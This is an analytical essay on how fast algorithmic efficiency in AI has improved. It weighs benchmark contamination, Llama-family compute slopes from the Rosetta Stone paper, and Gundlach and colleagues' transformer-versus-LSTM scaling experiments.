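Scores fell most among models behind the leading ones. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new questions at almost every size, and several little-known models near the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard did much worse. The scores of the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models fell little or not at all. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination, and think it more likely that strong models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones.

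In the regression, this pattern makes k positive, so progress looks faster than it is. Lines drawn through the model that reaches each score with the least compute are even more vulnerable to this bias, because a contaminated small model is especially likely to be one of those selected.

More recent evidence shows larger losses but doesn't establish which models lose most. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of two Chinese models on 89 software tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Unlike GSM1k, this test has no human results to show that the changed tasks are as hard as the originals, and it includes none of the closed models that set records.

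The same paper has evidence that contamination has become more common in later models. On nine of 63 tasks from another test, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden grading rules that were not in its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. The sample is small, but an increase in contamination from one version to the next would look like progress in a regression.

Four base models were also tested for leaked questions on 20 benchmarks. After answering a question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued by writing other questions and answers from the same test. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowers its average score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last of the four. The other three lose between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

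These losses can overstate inflation because they count every leaked question as wrong, though a model might have solved many of them anyway. They can also understate it because the check misses leaks that don't match the original exactly. It finds only 6% of HumanEval+ in ERNIE, although HumanEval+ consists of HumanEval problems with stricter tests.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho replies that models generalise somewhat beyond the tests. Ho thinks training for benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, but can't say by how much. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson had earlier lowered their estimates of software progress to account for such training.

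Phi-2 is a good example in Ho's favour. It scored six points lower on the fresh problems but still solved more than half, about as many as Llama 2 70B. By the usual formula, Phi-2 took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, 37 times less than Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released five months earlier. If GSM8K scores rise with compute as MMLU-Pro scores do, six points around 50% correspond to about a twofold difference in compute, so memorised questions explain only a small part of the 37-fold difference. Phi-2 also learned from text written by larger models, and its training figure leaves out their compute.

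## Estimates that hold the training recipe fixed

When a developer trains a family of models at several sizes with the same methods and data, comparing them can show how much the extra compute improved performance, because differences in methods can't bias the estimated compute slope. Comparing Phi-2 with Llama 2 70B doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the two models differ in data and methods as well as size.

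### A slope from three Llama families

The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues takes its slope from families that Meta had already released. It first places all models on one scale by modelling each benchmark score as

score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this equation to 1,324 scores estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. The fit doesn't use compute figures or release dates, so it assumes no relationship between capability and either of them.

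Ho and colleagues then relate capability to compute:

C = b × ln(compute) + q

Here b is the compute slope, and q is the quality of a model's algorithms and data, which rises over time as methods improve. Fitting this line separately to Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each family, gives three slopes that average 0.168. Subtracting 0.168 × ln(compute) from any model's capability leaves its q. Among undistilled models that set capability records, q rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the main estimate of 6× per year.

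For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, and GPT-4.5, released nine months later, has 2.09. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra compute accounts for 0.168 × ln(6.4/3.8), or 0.09, of the 0.32 difference in capability. The other 0.23 is a rise in q, equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.23/0.168), or about 4. With the Llama 2 slope of 0.20, the factor would be about 3, and with the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12, it would be more than 8.

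### Record-setting models and the best methods

The family slope removes one source of bias, but the yearly rise in q still depends on which models the researcher follows. Besides the models that set capability records, Ho and colleagues followed those with the highest q when released, whatever their capability. This gives an estimate of 9× per year, a halving time of 3.8 months.

A developer with enough compute can set a capability record with ordinary methods, so q doesn't have to rise with every record. The 6× figure is therefore closer to the frontier gain. It implies that methods and data contributed slightly more than half of the yearly rise in frontier capability (about 0.30 of 0.55 units). The 9× figure measures how quickly the best available recipe improved, whether or not anyone had yet used it in a record-setting run.

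The 9× may also be too high for the same reasons as Scher's lines through the models that used the least compute. Understated compute figures and a growing sample can both raise the highest q even if methods stay the same. The ranges also overlap, at 1× to 50× for the record-setters and 3× to 40× for the models with the best methods, so the data don't firmly establish a difference between the two groups.

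### How much the choice of family matters

| Family used for the slope | Compute slope | Yearly rise in q, record-setters | Progress per year, record-setters | Progress per year, best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |

Ho and colleagues measure the progress of the same models in each row. Only the slope changes, which shortens the halving time for the record-setters from 6 months to 2.8. Changing how capability is converted to compute would by itself raise the estimate from 4× to about 9×, and the larger rise in q accounts for the rest.

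The 95% intervals in the table are too narrow. They include the uncertainty in the trend of q but not the uncertainty in each slope, which is estimated from only four models.

In the post for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Scher objects that the main estimate rests on twelve Llama models. The objection is partly right. Those models determine only the slope, but the result is very sensitive to it. By interpolation between the rows of the table, leaving out Llama 3.1 would lower the estimate for the record-setters to slightly over 4× per year, and leaving out Llama 2 would raise it to about 10×.

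Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it. Meta used the largest model in training the smaller ones, which could have flattened the slope, but diminishing returns could have flattened it too. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and every size of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. According to DeepMind's Chinchilla coefficients, each tenfold increase in compute should lower the loss by 0.10 between the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, but by only 0.075 between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models. The drop in loss is therefore a quarter smaller for Llama 3.1, while its capability slope is 40% lower. To the extent that diminishing returns are the cause, the flat slope is not an error and would suit today's largest models better than the Llama 2 slope.

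When Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into the data, they could add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as a fourth family. Its slope of 0.15 lowers the average slightly, to 0.1625. The estimate for the record-setters is then about 5× per year, while the Qwen slope alone gives 8×. Adding another developer's models helps, but four slopes between 0.12 and 0.20 still leave a wide range of possible rates.

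### Other methods on the same data

An appendix to the *Rosetta Stone* paper estimates progress in several other ways:

| Method | Compute slope | Progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from all models, ignoring their dates | 0.22 | 2.7× for record-setters, 3.5× for the best methods |
| Average slope of the Llama families | 0.168 | 6× for record-setters, 9× for the best methods |
| Ordinary regression on compute and date | About 0.12 | 20× |
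| Compute needed at fixed capability levels | None needed | 10× (median) |

A compute slope fitted to all models without accounting for their dates is too steep. Later models have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes the effect of both. This bias, which Ho and colleagues recognise, makes algorithmic progress look too slow.

The ordinary regression, which adds the date, gives 20× per year (95% interval 7× to 40×). The paper doesn't state the compute slope, but the 0.37 yearly rise in capability and the factor of 20 imply a slope of about 0.12.

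Selection would produce about the difference between 6× and 20×. If the true slope is 0.168, a fitted slope of 0.12 implies that d, the slope of latent quality on ln(compute), is about −0.27. A model trained with a tenth of the compute of another from the same date would then be 1.8 times as efficient. If true progress is 6× per year and compute grows 5× per year, the regression should give 20× according to the bias formula. This check assumes that the average Llama slope is the true one. The Llama 3.1 slope is also about 0.12, and if that is the true slope, the regression has no such bias.

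The estimates at fixed capability levels come from bands 0.3 units wide. At the average Llama slope, 0.3 units correspond to about a 6× difference in compute, so a later model near the bottom of its band can look as much as a year more advanced than it is. Moving a band slightly can also change the estimate a lot. Moving it from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 lowers the estimate from 300× per year to 10× per year.

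Ho and colleagues also reversed this method, measuring how much capability rose at a fixed amount of compute. They grouped models whose compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a chosen level and fitted a trend to the best ones. Across 19 levels, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. This method measures the gain directly, without a compute slope. But some groups have only three or four models, and those at the highest compute levels, where the frontier gain matters most, have only three.

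Training for benchmarks could also have raised q. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, capabilities were 0.12 units higher on those for which leading developers had published scores than on the others, though the difference is not statistically significant. If it is real and arose over two years, removing it would lower the 6× estimate to about 4×.

### Has progress sped up?

Anson Ho's later best guess of 10× per year is well above the roughly 3× from the loss regression. Both could be right if progress has accelerated, since the loss regression only goes up to 2023 and doesn't cover post-training. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho considers a recent acceleration possible.

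The *Rosetta Stone* data offer some support for this. When Ho and colleagues allowed one change in the trend of frontier capability, the best fit put it in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards. If compute grew 5× a year throughout and the compute slope was always 0.168, methods and data improved about 1.6× per year before the change and 12× after it. With the Llama 2 slope, the rates would be 1.2× and 6×.

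These figures are rough, and the change in trend may be a false alarm. In simulated data with no acceleration, the detection procedure reported one 38% of the time on average. Even so, the figures show that a single yearly rate may average over very different periods, and that starting the sample a year earlier or later could change that rate considerably.

Epoch AI has continued to add models to a rescaled version of the capability scale, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166 points. But Epoch AI's list of work on software progress includes no newer estimate of the yearly rate. Updating the estimate would require both scores and training compute for the latest record-setting models, and developers rarely publish training compute.

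Ho also questions the 10× estimate. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a gain of 10× per year would make it about a million times as efficient. The designs of the two models don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and that some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

### What each improvement is worth

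*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests the idea that the gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models, which avoids the selection problem. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In each ablation, they replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

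| Change to the transformer | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the original kind | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside the network, instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for the size of training steps | Under 1.05× |

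Multiplying such savings together overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate the 2017 transformer, the older model needed 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the individual results. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T.

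Multiplying the separate savings also overestimates the saving from the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, predicting 21.7× where the experiment found 7.9×. Combining the gains that papers report for their own inventions would overestimate it even more, because Gundlach and colleagues find that those papers usually report larger gains than later comparisons do.

For methods that are hard to test in small models, the researchers relied on published results. They put the saving from mixture-of-experts designs at no more than 2×. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's post announcing the research, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, thinks this is too low because most comparisons don't train each design on its own best number of tokens. That number differs greatly between mixture-of-experts and dense models, so these comparisons don't show the full saving.

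Together, the tested components account for a gain of less than 10×, and other published improvements account for less than another 10×. The loss regression implies a gain of 22,000×, so a factor of more than 200 remains unexplained even under generous assumptions.

### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the models learned from the same collection of web text, and each design got its own search for a good learning rate, the size of the steps in which training adjusts the parameters. For each design they fitted

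loss = 1.9 + A × compute^(−α)

where 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017 version and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Because the transformer's exponent is larger, its advantage grows with compute. To match a transformer trained with compute X, an LSTM needs compute proportional to X^(0.093/0.067), or about X^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as X^0.39, which is a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in its compute. This is why the saving is 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives about 77×. The two versions of the transformer have almost the same exponent, so the factor saved by the later improvements barely changes with scale.

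The change from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law to DeepMind's Chinchilla law also helps large models more. The older law put most of any extra compute into parameters, while Chinchilla increases parameters and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues use the Chinchilla coefficients to derive a formula for the compute saving, which is almost zero at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 3× at 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴.

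In the latest version of the paper, these changes together reduce the compute needed by 3,360× between 2012 and 2023. Most of the reduction comes from the move to transformers and the correction of the scaling law. An earlier version gave a total of 6,930×, with savings of about 6× and 26× at the two loss targets, and some later work still uses those numbers.

A gain of 3,360× over 11 years is 2.1× per year, a halving time of 11 months. The loss regression's gain of 22,000× covers 2014 to 2023, so it is about 3× per year. The yearly rates are therefore much closer than the totals.

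The experiments also can't rule out the larger total. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the fitted losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or from 1.8× to 2.6× per year. When they changed the exponents without fixing those losses, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

### One halving time for models of every size

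If the saving grows with compute, the halving time depends on which training budgets are in the sample. The published curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer give approximately these results:

| Compute of the modern transformer | Saving over an LSTM | Halving time, if the saving arose over 2012–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 15× | 34 months |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 90× | 20 months |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 540× | 15 months |
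| 10²² FLOP | 3,200× | 11 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 19,000× | 9 months |

The methods are the same in every row, and nearly all the savings are extrapolated. The paper's total of 3,360× is for a budget of about 10²² FLOP, because Gundlach and colleagues use the trend among notable models rather than the largest runs. At 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same two curves would give the full 22,000×.

The saving grows from about 60× at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to more than 3,000× at 10²² FLOP, a range that covers most of the loss study's models. A regression with one rate of progress averages over these savings, so its estimate isn't specific to any compute budget. Adding large recent models would shorten the estimated halving time, and adding small ones would lengthen it, even if every compute figure were exact and every developer used the same methods at the same time.

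Growing compute budgets make this worse. Developers moved from LSTMs to transformers and then trained ever larger transformers. A regression with a single compute slope can't capture a slope that became steeper, so it may attribute part of compute's extra benefit to the date. Measured progress then continues as long as budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything new.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes that the usual equation, which multiplies compute by an efficiency factor that doesn't depend on scale, is misspecified. It gives an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only if compute grows too. It also suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up at the time, in which case those methods don't necessarily show which improvements were possible.

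It is less clear how common such methods are. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts many past improvements among them, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found only two that depended strongly on scale and little sign of scale dependence in most of their other tests. If newer methods generally helped large models more, the newest Llama family should have the steepest slope, but it has the flattest. This is weak evidence against the idea, because differences in training data or help from larger models could hide a steeper slope.

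The same problem affects the *Rosetta Stone* estimate, which assumes that progress raises q and leaves b unchanged. If b also changes, the difference in quality between two models depends on the amount of compute at which they are compared. With slopes of 0.20 and 0.12, comparing them at ten times the compute changes the difference by 0.18 units, or more than seven months of progress at 0.297 units a year. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, but they had too few frontier models at widely different scales to test it.

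### Progress compared with what?

The rate also depends on which older method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same recipe, each trained with more compute than the last. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency rises 63% a year, a halving time of 17 months, because the transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. (The exponents in the paper's latest version give about 75% if compute grows 4.2× per year.) Measured against dense transformers, the saving is always 2×, so the rate of progress is zero.

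Both results are correct. The 63% means that an LSTM would keep falling further behind the transformer even though nobody has improved the transformer, so a developer who already uses transformers gains nothing. Effective compute is ambiguous in the same way because it also depends on a reference method. A long regression that starts with LSTMs will tend to show faster progress than one that starts with transformers, even if both cover the same recent models.

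The 1.1× per year in Tadepalli's model of an intelligence explosion comes from dividing the earlier total of 6,930× by the 2,700× that came from scale-dependent changes. This leaves about 2.6× over 11 years, or a halving time of roughly eight years. It is a reasonable estimate of what better architectures and training procedures contributed independently of scale, but it is too low for algorithmic progress as a whole because the experiments held the data fixed.

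### From small experiments to large models

The large totals depend on extrapolating the LSTM curve more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the data. According to the published fit, an LSTM would need between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to match a modern transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, but the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Even the 29× saving appears to lie outside the tested range, since the LSTM in that comparison would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP by the same fit.

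In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and says it extends five orders of magnitude, up to the compute of the transformers. Ho also points out that the dependence on scale could itself change, so the advantage might level off or grow faster in models far larger than those in the experiments.

The result also depends on how well the LSTMs were trained. To train them well, Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout, which had helped older LSTMs on small datasets but made these ones worse, and checked that a second layer didn't help. The transformer's exponent agrees with other experiments, but they found very little research on scaling LSTMs to compare with, and they concede that a more thorough search for good settings could narrow the gap.

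The earlier comparisons they cite are mixed. Droppo and Elibol found that transformers also have the larger exponent in speech models. Bansal and colleagues found that several designs, including an LSTM-transformer hybrid, benefit about equally from more data. A larger experiment, still below frontier scale, could help settle this. If LSTMs trained with 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP still followed the fitted curve, the case for the extrapolation would be much stronger.

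The experiments provide the least evidence about data and post-training. Every model learned from the same web text, and none received further training to follow instructions or reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claimed tenfold efficiency gain for one carefully selected dataset, although most of the common web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of three of each other. A gain of about 6.5× from better data would raise 3,360× to 22,000×.

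The omission matters more for recent years. Ho thinks that capabilities improved over the year before the February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than methods that need larger budgets. The Llama-based estimate includes such gains, because q covers data and the benchmark scores reflect post-training. An estimate of 6× per year for recent models is therefore compatible with one of 2.1× per year for architectures and training procedures up to 2023.
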